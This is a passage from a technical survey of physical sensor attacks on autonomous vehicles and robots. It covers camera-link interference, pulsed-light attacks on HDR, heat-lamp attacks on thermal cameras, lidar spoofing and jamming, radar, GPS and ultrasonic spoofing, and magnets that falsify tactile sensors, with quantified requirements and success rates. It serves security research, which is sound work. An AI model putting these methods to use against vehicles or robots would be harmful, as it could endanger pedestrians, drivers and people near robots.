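*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) studied radio interference with the link that carries the image from the sensor to the processor. The link sends each row of the image as a separate packet, and interference can make the receiver lose some packets. A lost row can also change the colours of the rows after it.

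Losing rows of pixel data can leave a discoloured strip in an image because each pixel measures only one colour. In a common layout, red and green pixels alternate in one row, and green and blue pixels alternate in the next. If a row goes missing and the following rows move up to fill the gap, the processor treats green and blue values as red and green ones. The colours stay wrong until another lost row restores the order.

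*Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple simulation of this. Suppose part of a red sign has a red value of 200 and green and blue values of 40. After the shift, the red and blue pixels both contain green values of 40. Half of the green pixels contain blue values of 40 and the other half contain red values of 200, averaging 120. The sign therefore turns green. A grey surface does not change because its three colour values are equal.

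The attacker cannot choose the new colours, because they depend on the scene. Stronger interference produces more strips, and its timing should affect where they appear. Jiang and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of whether an attacker could aim for a particular result. Liao and colleagues report that Jiang's team also showed that a credit-card-sized device placed near a car's camera could start the interference while the car was in use.

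Liao and colleagues checked their simulation against 300 images from real radio attacks. Several object detectors lost similar amounts of accuracy on the simulated and real images, and the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers then simulated attacks on 10,000 driving photographs. The table shows the results in clear weather for YOLOP, a model that detects objects and marks the area where a car can drive. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

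| Strips per image | Object detection | Drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.755 | 0.913 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.648 | 0.898 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.438 | 0.856 |
| 13 to 20 | 0.255 | 0.807 |

The object-detection score fell by about two-thirds, while the drivable-area score fell by only about a tenth. Two other models showed the same pattern. One likely reason is that roads are large and mostly grey, so the colour shift leaves much of their appearance unchanged. A car affected this way might still follow the road but miss a motorcycle on it.

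Radio waves can also disturb a camera's signal before it becomes digital. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) injected interference into the analog part of the sensor, leaving rainbow-coloured patterns in the image that error checks on the data link would not catch.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A single exposure often cannot capture both a bright sky and a dark doorway. Many cameras therefore use temporal high dynamic range (HDR), which merges several exposures of different lengths taken in quick succession. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones preserve it in dark areas. The method assumes that the lighting stays the same throughout. Ordinary LED flicker violates this assumption, and in *Lights, Camera, Attack* (September 2026), Domeke, Kühr and colleagues showed that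 an attacker can violate it deliberately, using an attack they called FLASH.

The table shows invented pixel values for a dim scene under three kinds of lighting.

| Exposure | No added light | Steady added light | Pulse during the long exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 ms | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| 64 ms | 128 | 192 | 255 (saturated) |

Without added light, dividing each value by its exposure time gives a scene brightness of 2 per millisecond. Steady light raises this to 3 in all three exposures, so the values still match and the merged picture is just brighter. The pulse affects only the long exposure, which then gives at least 4 while the others still give 2. Long exposures are more likely to record a pulse, but the attack does not depend on hitting a particular exposure.

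A common way to merge exposures is a weighted average,

Ê = Σ w_j(I_j/Δt_j) / Σ w_j,

where I_j is the pixel value in exposure j, Δt_j the exposure time and w_j the weight. Domeke and colleagues identify two ways in which the added light can darken the result. If the software keeps the long exposure, it overestimates the brightness of the scene. With equal weights, the estimate in the example rises from 2 to about 2.7. The next stage, tone mapping, compresses the brightness range to fit an ordinary image, and it may darken the whole picture to compensate.

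If the software instead discards the long exposure because it is saturated, the camera loses the only exposure that captured the dim scene well. The remaining values of 2 and 16 are close to black, and ordinary noise can hide much of the detail. Domeke and colleagues could not inspect the software in commercial cameras, so they do not know which explanation applies to each model.

Seven cameras were tested indoors in low light, with the light source two metres away. For comparison, each camera also recorded with no added light, with steady light of the same measured strength, and with flashes at random frequencies. The table shows how many frames were at least 80% darker under FLASH than under steady light, and how many were at least 80% darker than under random flashes.

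| Camera | Against steady light | Against random flashes | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Some frames nearly black |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Some dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brighter |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Brighter than steady light, slightly darker than random flashes |
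| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |

These percentages depend partly on the comparison with steady light, which makes a dim picture much brighter. A frame that misses the pulse can therefore count as extremely dark. The camera without HDR also had frames at least 50% darker in 27% to 30% of cases, so merging exposures cannot be the only cause.

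The Wyze security camera provides stronger evidence. Its median brightness was 11.2 without added light, 68.2 with steady light and 81.5 with random flashes, but only 9.0 under FLASH, darker than with no added light. The camera automatically switches on its spotlight or infrared mode when a scene seems too dark. It did so in all 10 trials under FLASH, but in none of the 10 with steady light or the 10 with random flashes.

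The eighth platform was the comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. Domeke and colleagues installed it in a parked car and placed the light three metres in front of its camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on a clear road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but under FLASH it displayed neither. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, and the contrast between the cone and its background fell by up to 90.8%. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare and a dark band elsewhere in the picture.

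This test had no steady-light comparison, so ordinary glare might also have made the path disappear. The test also did not cover OpenPilot's internal detections or plans, and because the car was parked, it could not show how the car would have moved.

Distance and daylight severely limit the attack. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 60.6 levels at two metres to 12.6 at eight metres. In a separate comparison, the median change was 60.4 levels in darkness but about 6 in a dimly lit room. In a night-time simulation at four metres, a tenfold increase in the light's power raised the darkening from 15% to 80%, but under daytime lighting the change never exceeded 3.5%. The simulated effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres. Cameras that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment should avoid the problem, and Domeke and colleagues tested software that rejects an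 inconsistent exposure before merging it with the others.

The attacker does not need to know the camera's exposure schedule or match it exactly. But the same light darkened some cameras and brightened others, so an attacker cannot predict the result without testing the camera first.

### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras form an image from the infrared radiation that objects emit, so they can detect people in darkness or fog. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) used an inexpensive ceramic heat lamp, which gives off no visible light, to mislead these cameras by exploiting three weaknesses in how they form and process images.

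The first weakness is in equalisation, the step that converts thousands of raw heat levels into 256 shades of grey. Cameras normally give more shades to the temperatures where detail is scarce. In scenes with widely varied temperatures, however, a common method falls back on a simple linear scale:

I_new = 255 · (I − I_min)/(I_max − I_min),

apart from a constant factor. Suppose the coldest object in a scene has a raw value of 1,000, the hottest 1,500 and a pedestrian 1,400. The pedestrian appears at level 204, close to white. If a lamp raises the maximum to 6,000, the pedestrian drops to level 20, close to black. The lamp does not have to be near the pedestrian, because the scale applies to the whole image.

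The measurements fit this explanation. A pedestrian's brightness fell by 91% with the lamp two metres from the camera and by 50% at 20 metres, and the pedestrian's position made no difference. In an outdoor test at night, three detectors found a crossing pedestrian in at least 96% of images without the lamp. With the lamp, they missed the pedestrian in every image from two of the three cameras. The best detector still found the pedestrian in up to 46% of images from the third camera, which used a different equalisation method. At 40 km/h, detectors missed the pedestrian in 93% to 100% of images from the first two cameras and in 43% to 78% of images from the third.

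The researchers set one of the first two cameras to produce the linear scale, to imitate a scene with varied temperatures. That camera's results therefore apply to scenes that produce the linear scale naturally. In three public collections of thermal images, 19%, 35% and 61% of scenes did so at a typical setting.

The second weakness is in calibration. The pixels of a thermal camera drift as it warms up, so the camera regularly estimates a correction for each one and subtracts it. If a hot object stays in view around the time of calibration, the camera treats part of its heat as drift. When the object has gone, the camera still subtracts the correction, which leaves a dark patch in the object's shape. The correction behaves like a moving average,

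I_t = ω·I_new + (1 − ω)·I_(t−1),

so the patch develops gradually. With the value of ω = 0.2 that Bhupathiraju and colleagues inferred for one camera, it takes about 31 seconds to reach full strength. It then remains until the next calibration, typically a few minutes after the last.

The researchers covered part of the lamp with foil so that the heat formed a human outline. After removing the lamp, they drove the cameras along a road at 40 km/h, and detectors reported a false pedestrian in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of images from the three cameras. An attacker could be far away by then. But to create the patch, the researchers had to hold the lamp half a metre from two of the cameras and three metres from the other, near the time of calibration. An attacker might manage this with a car stopped at a traffic light, but not easily with a moving car.

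The third weakness is in the lens. Heat reflecting between its surfaces creates a fainter second image, or ghost, on the opposite side of the picture. If the optical centre is at (x_o, y_o) and the lamp appears at (x_s, y_s), the ghost appears at (2x_o − x_s, 2y_o − y_s). In ordinary cameras ghosts usually have the shape of the aperture, but in the thermal camera they kept the shape of the lamp, so a human outline produced a human-shaped ghost. The three detectors reported it as a pedestrian in 61% to 100% of images when the camera was still and one to two metres from the lamp. When the camera moved at 2.5 km/h, the rates were 76%, 28% and 24%.

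Adding a visible-light camera, which does not record the lamp's heat, may not solve the problem. Bhupathiraju and colleagues simulated the equalisation fault on two models that combine visible and thermal images, leaving the visible images unchanged. The pedestrian-detection score, which had been at least 0.94 for both models, fell by 0.80 for one and 0.31 for the other. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of heat-based attacks, notes that driving systems often give thermal detections more weight when visible contrast is poor. At night or in fog, when a robot most needs its thermal camera, the visible image may be too weak to correct the thermal one.

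## Imitated signals: lidar, radar, satellite positioning and touch

Many robots rely on sensors built to detect one particular signal, such as the reflection of their own laser pulse or a satellite's broadcast. If an attacker sends a close enough copy of that signal, the sensor measures the copy correctly, so engineers would not call the resulting error "noise". Noise filters remove readings that scatter around the true value or fall outside the expected range, and a good copy can produce readings that do neither.

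### How lidar measures distance

A lidar fires each of its laser pulses in a known direction. If the reflection arrives after a time t, the distance is

r = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the return journey. A reflection that arrives after 200 nanoseconds comes from a surface 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the distance by 15 centimetres. Repeating this in thousands of directions gives a point cloud, a list of positions in three dimensions.

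Suppose an attacker's pulse of the right wavelength reaches the receiver during this wait and is stronger than the true reflection. The lidar then calculates the distance from the attacker's pulse, but still assigns the point to the direction of its own. As Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, explain, a point can therefore move only along its laser beam:

x' = x + δ · x/‖x‖.

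Here x is the position of the point relative to the lidar, and δ is the distance by which it shifts.

A digital attacker can move any point in three dimensions. An attacker with a laser can at most change the distance recorded for each beam, assuming that the lidar records one reflection per pulse. If a post stands 10 metres straight ahead, the attacker can make it appear 6 or 25 metres ahead, but not a metre to the left. To put a false post on the left, the attacker has to change the readings of beams that already point left, which removes the true points on those beams. A laser therefore cannot produce many of the point clouds that an optimisation program could generate.

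Timing also limits where an attacker can place false points. A device at distance D detects the lidar's pulse after a time D/c, where c is the speed of light, and an immediate reply reaches the lidar at 2D/c. The false point then appears at distance D, so an attacker who only replies can't create points closer than the device. To place a point closer, the attacker has to send the false pulse before the lidar's pulse arrives, which requires predicting when the lidar will fire.

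### Sixty false points

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, improved an earlier attack that could create only ten false points. They created about 100 across 8 degrees, of which about 60 were reliable. Their goal was to make Baidu's Apollo driving system detect a nonexistent obstacle about five metres in front of a car.

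Researchers recorded the false points indoors and added them to lidar recordings from real roads. Apollo detected no obstacle, even when they placed the points at 100 different angles or tried 100 random shapes.

The researchers then searched for arrangements of points that would mislead Apollo's neural network. Apollo divides the surroundings into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and gives the network eight values for each cell, such as the number of points and their greatest height. The search adjusted only the angle, distance and vertical scale of the whole group of points, which kept each candidate close to something the laser could produce.

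Ordinary optimisation often got stuck because the attack's objective changed erratically over small steps and hardly at all over large ones. Starting from many positions across the target area raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. The rate was about 75% with all 60 points.

The attack needed so few points partly because of how Apollo groups them. One successful attack used 20 false points, but the obstacle that Apollo detected contained 283, and the rest were ordinary reflections from the road. The grid discards much of the height information, so the software could merge the road surface with the false points.

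In Apollo's simulator, a false obstacle made a car brake from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second, and another kept a car waiting after the traffic light turned green. The simulator does not model vehicle physics, so these results show what the software would decide but not how a real car would move. Cao and colleagues did not aim a laser at a moving vehicle.

### Lidars with varied pulse timing

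Sato and colleagues studied nine lidars. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 false points, spread across more than 80 degrees, into the output of the lidar model that Cao's team had attacked. This was enough to draw a person, a car or a line of text. Individual points were typically off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. These distances correspond to timing errors of 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds.

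A nearby car normally produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so this attacker can imitate one without exploiting a weakness in the neural network. Unlike a model fooled by a digital adversarial example, the detector responds correctly to the data when it reports a car.

However, only one of the lidars allowed this much control. Another older model fires two beams at once, so its false points came in pairs at the same distance. Newer lidars vary the interval between pulses at random, originally to avoid interference from other lidars. If the attacker's prediction of the firing time is wrong by Δt, the false point's distance is off by cΔt/2, where c is the speed of light. The measured variation in firing time gave position errors with standard deviations from 1.5 to 110 metres, which would scatter the points of a false car along their beams.

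The researchers added such scattered points to recorded scenes to see how detectors respond. The table shows how often the attack made one detector design, PointPillars, trained on five datasets, report a vehicle that wasn't there.

| Training data | Fixed timing | Varied timing, average |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100% | 30% |
| Lyft | 100% | 90% |
| nuScenes | 100% | 100% |
| Waymo | 100% | 16% |
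| Apollo | 88% | 10% |

The Lyft and nuScenes versions detected a vehicle from as few as 10 of its points, chosen at random. The test also counted any detection that overlapped the intended position, even if its size or shape was wrong. Varied timing stops an attacker from arranging false points in a chosen pattern, but some detectors still falsely detect a vehicle in the scattered points.

Removing an object is easier because the false points can go anywhere. The attacker fires pulses faster than the lidar does, so at least one arrives during every measurement. If the attacker sends f pulses per second, each affected point moves to a random distance between zero and c/(2f), where c is the speed of light. With 0.4 microseconds between pulses, for example, the points would scatter between 0 and 60 metres, and the object's shape would disappear.

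In two lidars that vary their timing, this attack removed 80% and 91% of the points within the affected angle. It removed only 25% in a third, mainly because its field of view is unusually tall. It hardly affected a fourth, because the researchers had no laser of the right wavelength. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed five real cars for more than ten seconds.

*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the point cloud from a jammed lidar as nearly random, with no structure left from which to recover the scene. Each false point still looks like an ordinary reflection on its own.

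### Tests at driving speed

Earlier researchers had attacked lidars moving at about 5 km/h or less, from at most 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the lidar of a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, beginning when the car was about 110 metres away. The car drove along a private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of its lane, and the attacker's roadside device tried to remove the pedestrian from the point cloud.

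The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, compared with runs without an attack. Lidar A varies its pulse timing, while Lidar B uses pulse authentication, which checks whether a returning signal matches the one the lidar sent. The two lidars also used different detectors.

| Distance to pedestrian | A, attack | A, no attack | B, attack | B, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
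| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. With lidar A, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was about 20 metres away. Driving more slowly did not make the attack more successful.

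The success rates for lidar B overstate the attack's effect. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack, and in the last ten metres it missed less often under attack. The results show a large effect only beyond 30 metres.

The researchers also created a false wall in the readings of an older lidar with fixed timing. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h and the wall appeared 20 to 30 metres ahead, the wall contained about 1,000 points on average.

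Sato and colleagues tested whether driving software would respond dangerously only at much lower speeds, using a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable car. When the attack removed the car's points from the lidar data, the vehicle drove into the car at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, a false wall made the vehicle stop and wait for as long as the attack continued. Autoware detected objects by grouping nearby points, so these attacks did not depend on a weakness in a neural network.

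The researchers think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible. The inference is reasonable, but it combines detection results at 60 km/h with driving results at walking and cycling speeds, and the driving tests used an older lidar. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still describes lidar attacks as hard to sustain against moving platforms, but the 2025 tests show that automatic tracking can overcome this difficulty on a straight, flat road.

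### Radar and ultrasound

Radar uses radio waves to measure distance. Many car radars send a wave whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing wave has reached a higher frequency, and the difference Δf gives the distance:

r = c·Δf/(2S),

where S is the rate at which the frequency rises. This formula applies to a stationary object, because movement also changes the frequency of the echo.

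An attacker can jam a radar by sending strong radio waves near its operating frequency, which hide the echoes of real objects. The attacker can also imitate an echo by sending a wave whose frequency rises in the same pattern as the radar's own signal, so the radar calculates a distance to an object that does not exist.

Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, review physical tests of jamming and imitating radar signals. Jamming prevented a radar from detecting neighbouring vehicles. Imitated signals created false objects whose distance kept changing, because the attacker varied the slope of the wave so that it coincided with the radar's listening period. Both attacks worked only on slowly moving vehicles.

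Parking sensors also measure distance by timing echoes, but they use ultrasound. Jamming can hide a parked car, and false echoes can make a vehicle stop when nothing is in its way. Modas and colleagues report that such attacks worked on a reversing vehicle from up to 10 metres away. Attackers need less precise timing than with lidar because sound is much slower than light. An echo from an object one metre away takes about 6 milliseconds to return, while a lidar reflection from the same distance takes less than 7 nanoseconds. But the false echo must still arrive after the sensor finishes sending its pulse and before the first true echo.

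### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver sends nothing and has no pulse of its own to compare with what arrives. It calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. For satellite i, the measured distance is

ρᵢ = ‖p − sᵢ‖ + cb,

where p is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for the three coordinates of p and for b.

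Jamming overpowers the satellites' faint signals so that the receiver can't calculate its position, while imitation makes it calculate a false one. Modas and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which the attacker first jams the receiver until it loses the satellites and then transmits stronger copies of their signals on the same frequency. If the receiver locks on to the copies, the attacker controls the position it calculates.

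In a replay attack, the attacker records real satellite signals and retransmits them. If the attacker delays them all equally, every ρᵢ grows by the same amount. The receiver treats this increase as part of its clock error b and calculates the position of the attacker's recording antenna, however long the delay. To choose another position, the attacker has to delay each satellite's signal separately. Each extra microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to the measured distance.

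According to Modas and colleagues, a simulated replay attack displaced the calculated position by hundreds of kilometres. A robot could easily recognise a jump of that size as impossible. A gradual displacement is harder to detect, and its effect depends on how the robot combines satellite positions with data from its other sensors.

Many robots also use lidar to estimate their position, particularly indoors. They compare each scan with a map or with earlier scans, and find the movement that best aligns the two. False points can distort this alignment. Suppose 900 true points match a robot that has not moved, while 100 false points match a movement of one metre. A simple least-squares average gives an error of 0.1 metres. In a long, plain corridor, however, the side walls look the same all the way along, so perhaps only 50 points, on the end wall, show how far along the robot is. The same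 100 false points would then produce an error of 100/150, or about 0.67 metres.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) introduces a score for how vulnerable this alignment is to false points. An attack guided by the score made a real lidar-equipped robot misjudge its position over a long route. Earlier attacks of this kind often failed in city streets and furnished rooms, where many true points fix the robot's position. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, succeeded much more often in such places by changing the false points over time to mimic how a scan changes when a robot moves.

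### Magnets and robotic touch

A magnetic touch sensor measures how hard a robot is pressing on something. A magnet sits inside a soft pad, above a group of magnetic-field detectors. Pressure squeezes the pad and brings the magnet closer to the detectors, while a sideways force shifts the magnet to one side. The sensor's software calculates the force in three directions from the change in the magnetic field.

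In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a small magnet hidden under a sticker on an object can falsify these force readings. This is an unusual kind of imitation because the attacker uses a magnetic field to fool a sensor meant to measure force. It works because the detectors inside the sensor measure magnetic fields and cannot distinguish the field of the attacker's magnet from that of the magnet in the pad.

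Manufacturers did anticipate magnetic interference. The Earth and nearby electronics also produce magnetic fields, so some sensors subtract the readings of neighbouring detectors. The field of a small magnet falls with the cube of distance. If the nearer of two detectors is at distance r from a magnet and the other is s farther away in the same direction, the ratio of their readings is

B₁/B₂ = ((r + s)/r)³.

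The table shows the result for detectors 2 millimetres apart.

| Distance to nearer detector | Ratio of readings | Share of nearer reading left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 300 mm | 1.02 | 2% |
| 50 mm | 1.12 | 11% |
| 10 mm | 1.73 | 42% |
| 5 mm | 2.74 | 64% |

Subtraction removes nearly all of the field from a source 300 millimetres away but preserves most of the field from a source 5 millimetres away. It has to preserve nearby fields because the sensor's own magnet is only a few millimetres from the detectors.

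Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with everyday objects placed 10 millimetres from two commercial sensors. A pair of earbuds had a stronger magnetic field than the small magnet, but on the better-protected sensor only the magnet caused a lasting false force. The effect depends on how sharply the field changes between detectors. The earbuds' field probably changes less sharply because its source is larger or lies deeper inside the casing. The magnet also produced false forces of 1.05 and 1.31 newtons on two other sensors from the same manufacturer, compared with 1.53 newtons on the first.

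To control the false force, the researchers bought a sensor of the same model as the target and measured its response to magnets 882 times, in many positions. They used these measurements to build a map that predicts the false force a magnet produces at any point near the sensor. They then looked for positions where a magnet changes one force reading strongly and the others only a little. A single magnet could produce a false pressing force of about 4.2 newtons, with less than 0.7 newtons in either sideways direction. Turning the magnet over reversed the force, so an attacker can make the sensor's reading either too high or too low.

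They tested the attack on a robotic arm that picks up a small paper box. The gripper closes until the sensor measures between 1.3 and 2 newtons. The arm lifts the box if five readings in a row, taken over about a tenth of a second, stay in this range. Without a magnet, it succeeded in all 20 trials.

| | No magnet | Magnet adds force | Magnet subtracts force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First force reading | 5 s | 4.1 s | 4 s |
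| Force threshold reached | 6.5 s | 4.5 s | About 9 s |
| Result | Box moved safely | Box dropped | Box crushed |

When the magnet added force, the sensor registered contact before the gripper had a firm hold, so the arm lifted too soon and dropped the box. The gripper kept squeezing when the magnet cancelled part of the real force. The robot's own movement strengthened the attack in both cases, because the false force grew steeply as the sensor got closer to the magnet.

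A humanoid robot made similar mistakes. It was supposed to move its hand towards a vase and withdraw after a light touch, which it did in all 20 trials without a magnet. When a magnet increased the measured force, the robot withdrew before touching the vase. When the magnet reduced the measured force, the robot kept pushing until the vase fell over.

A robot does not always grip an object in the same place, so the researchers also shifted the arm's grip away from the magnets in one-millimetre steps, making 20 attempts at each step in each of four directions. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time when the grip was off by up to 8 millimetres, and less often at 9 millimetres. This margin is useful to an attacker because a mobile robot in another study positioned its gripper with an average error of less than 6 millimetres. But 20 attempts are too few to establish the success rate precisely,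 since an attack that fails one time in ten would still succeed 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

The 95% figure comes from a test of grip position that covered only added force on the robotic arm, so it does not apply to crushing objects or to the humanoid. Both robots followed fixed paths and used touch alone to decide when to stop. A robot that also monitored its gripper's motor current would have a second indication of contact, which the magnet is not designed to falsify.

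## What the attacker must control: aim, timing, power and knowledge

The practical demands of sensor-noise attacks vary widely, and the table gives only the typical case for each type. A magnet hidden under a sticker keeps falsifying a robot's touch readings after the attacker has left, whereas hiding a pedestrian from a car's lidar requires the attacker to keep a laser aimed at the sensor while the car approaches.

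| | Digital edit | Printed pattern | Injected signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | Every input value | Thousands of printed points, fewer when seen from a distance | One to several hundred |
| Precision | Exact | Limited by the printer and the camera's resolution | Limited by aim, clocks and the sensor's response |
| Repeatability | Exact | Varies with viewpoint and lighting | Also varies with timing and the device |
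| Limit on size | A bound such as ε | Area and printable colours | Power, distance and the sensor's maximum reading |
| Knowledge needed | The model, or many queries to it | The model or a similar one | Usually the sensor, and the model too for a chosen error |
| Feedback | The model's output | Tests on a copy, usually none after placement | Tests on a copy, then the robot's visible behaviour |
| Can the attacker switch it off? | Yes, while access lasts | Only by removing or covering it | Usually yes |

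The hidden magnet is an exception in the last row. Most printed patches also affect every passing vehicle, and Liu and colleagues point out that this makes discovery more likely.

A patch must also be small enough to escape notice and fit the robot's workspace. In simulation, *VLAGuard* (2026) varied the patch area from zero to 8% of the robot's view and found that task failures rose sharply with size.

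### Aim at a moving target

At a distance of 100 metres, an aiming error of one degree moves a laser beam about 1.7 metres to the side. To keep a beam half a metre wide on a lidar at that distance, the attacker must aim to within about 0.14 degrees. A wider beam allows larger errors but spreads the same power over a larger area, so a beam ten times as wide is 100 times less intense.

In tests at 60 km/h, Sato and colleagues found that wider beams removed more of a pedestrian's points. When the car was 20 to 30 metres away, one narrow beam removed 61% of the points, while two wider beams removed 97%.

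The attacker also has to find the lidar. Software trained to recognise one in ordinary camera images found it in every trial at 5 metres and in none at 10 metres. Sato and colleagues solved this by detecting the infrared light that the lidar emits. They assumed a straight, flat road and a known lidar height, so their device only had to turn left and right. A bend, a hill or a passing truck could break the line of sight.

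Some attackers don't have to aim at the sensor. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, shone rapidly changing light onto a traffic sign, which reflected it into a car's camera. They still had to track the car, because the light has to change while the camera is exposing the rows that contain the sign, and the sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches.

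### Distance and background light

Sound from a loudspeaker spreads out and needs less careful aim than a laser, but it weakens quickly. If a source of power P radiates equally in all directions, the intensity at distance r is

I = P/(4πr²).

Son and colleagues placed their loudspeaker ten centimetres from each gyroscope. At ten metres, 100 times as far away, the same loudspeaker would deliver 1/10,000 of the intensity. An attacker would need 10,000 times the power to make up for this, so an attack that needed one watt at ten centimetres would need ten kilowatts at ten metres.

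A motion sensor's false reading falls less steeply with distance than the sound's intensity, because the sensor responds to sound pressure, which is proportional to the square root of intensity. The false reading at ten metres would therefore be 1/100 as strong. A camera responds to intensity itself, so moving a lamp from two metres to eight should cut its effect to a sixteenth. In the FLASH tests on an iPhone, however, the median change in brightness fell only to about a fifth. Saturation and the phone's image processing probably hid part of the difference.

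Yan and colleagues note that an attacker can extend the range by spending more on a stronger signal. According to Xiao and colleagues, more power also makes the equipment larger and can endanger the attacker. Strong ultrasound can also produce audible noise that reveals the attack. Concentrating the signal in one direction avoids some of these problems but makes aiming harder.

The signal's effect also depends on its strength relative to whatever else reaches the sensor. If the ordinary light on a surface is ten times as strong as the light from the attacker's lamp, the lamp can brighten the surface by at most 10%. A shorter exposure does not improve this contrast because it reduces both kinds of light by the same proportion.

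In laboratory tests by Guo and colleagues, the stripe attack weakened as the ambient light grew stronger, and they warn that it may not suit signs in direct sunlight. But bright surroundings also lead cameras to use shorter exposures, which make the stripes sharper. The attack worked well across the tested distances at exposures of 1/750 of a second or less, but never produced the intended label at 1/250 of a second. It also worked outdoors on partly cloudy days, although Sayles and colleagues had expected attacks of this kind to be limited to dim or controlled indoor lighting.

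Background sound is probably less of an obstacle to attacks on motion sensors. Resonance makes the sensor respond mainly to a narrow range of pitches, so traffic or machinery noise outside that range would hardly interfere with the attacker's tone.

### Synchronisation with the sensor's clock

As the aliasing example showed, a tiny clock error can turn a constant false reading into an oscillation. In light attacks on rolling-shutter cameras, a similar error makes the stripes drift across the image. Suppose a camera starts an image every 40 milliseconds and a new row every 20 microseconds. If the attacker's light pattern repeats every 39.8 milliseconds, it arrives 0.2 milliseconds earlier in each image, so the stripes move up ten rows per image, or 500 rows in two seconds.

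Repeating the pattern every 40 milliseconds stops this movement, but the height at which the stripes stay depends on when the attacker started. To choose the height, the attacker needs to know when the camera starts each image. Guo and colleagues learned this by attaching a device to the camera's power cable, which requires physical access to the car.

One study compared several versions of the attack by driving past a stop sign at about 10 km/h. In its results table, the figures for attacks matched to the camera's timing assume an attacker who knows the sign classifier's parameters.

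| Light pattern | Frames with any wrong label | Frames with the main wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost none | Almost none |
| Designed stripes, timing not matched | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Repetition rate matched | 81.5% | About 50% |
| Rate and starting time matched | At least 89.5% | 83.2% |
| Rate and starting time matched, car not tracked | 48.2% | 35.3% |

The main wrong label is the one the attacker chose in the last two rows and the most frequent wrong label in the others. Matching the repetition rate was enough to disrupt the classifier in most frames, and the starting time mattered mainly for choosing the resulting label. The researchers trained the classifier themselves, so a commercial system may respond differently.

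In lidar attacks that depend on timing, the attacker must first detect the lidar's pulses. *You Can't See Me* (2022) identifies synchronisation and aiming as the two main challenges against a moving vehicle. A lidar's beams are far apart by the time they reach a distant roadside, so a small light detector often misses them. Sato and colleagues used a large curved mirror to collect more light. Missed pulses were still the main reason their attack on the lidar with pulse authentication weakened as the car came closer.

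### Differences between sensors and models

An attacker who has tested one camera cannot assume that another will respond the same way. In stationary tests, Liu and colleagues aimed the same laser at four cameras, using a patch and laser settings designed for each camera. The attack hid objects in at least 96.7% of frames on every camera. It created false objects in 96% of frames on a webcam but only 56% on a phone, averaged over three detectors. The laser left a brighter stripe in the phone's images, which helped hide objects but made false ones less convincing. These figures cover the best 150 consecutive frames of each recording.

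Two sensors of the same model are usually much more alike than sensors of different models. Guo and colleagues measured the delay between one camera's electrical signal and the start of its image, then used that delay to position stripes in images from another camera of the same model. The error was at most 6 rows out of 1,088. Zhang and colleagues likewise prepared their magnet attack on a purchased copy of the touch sensor, without access to the robot, its software or its live data.

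*SoK: Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* goes further and describes attacks that bias a sensor's readings as applicable to any robot with the same type of sensor. The camera results suggest this is too broad, because the signal that exploits a flaw can differ between sensor models even if the whole sensor type shares the flaw.

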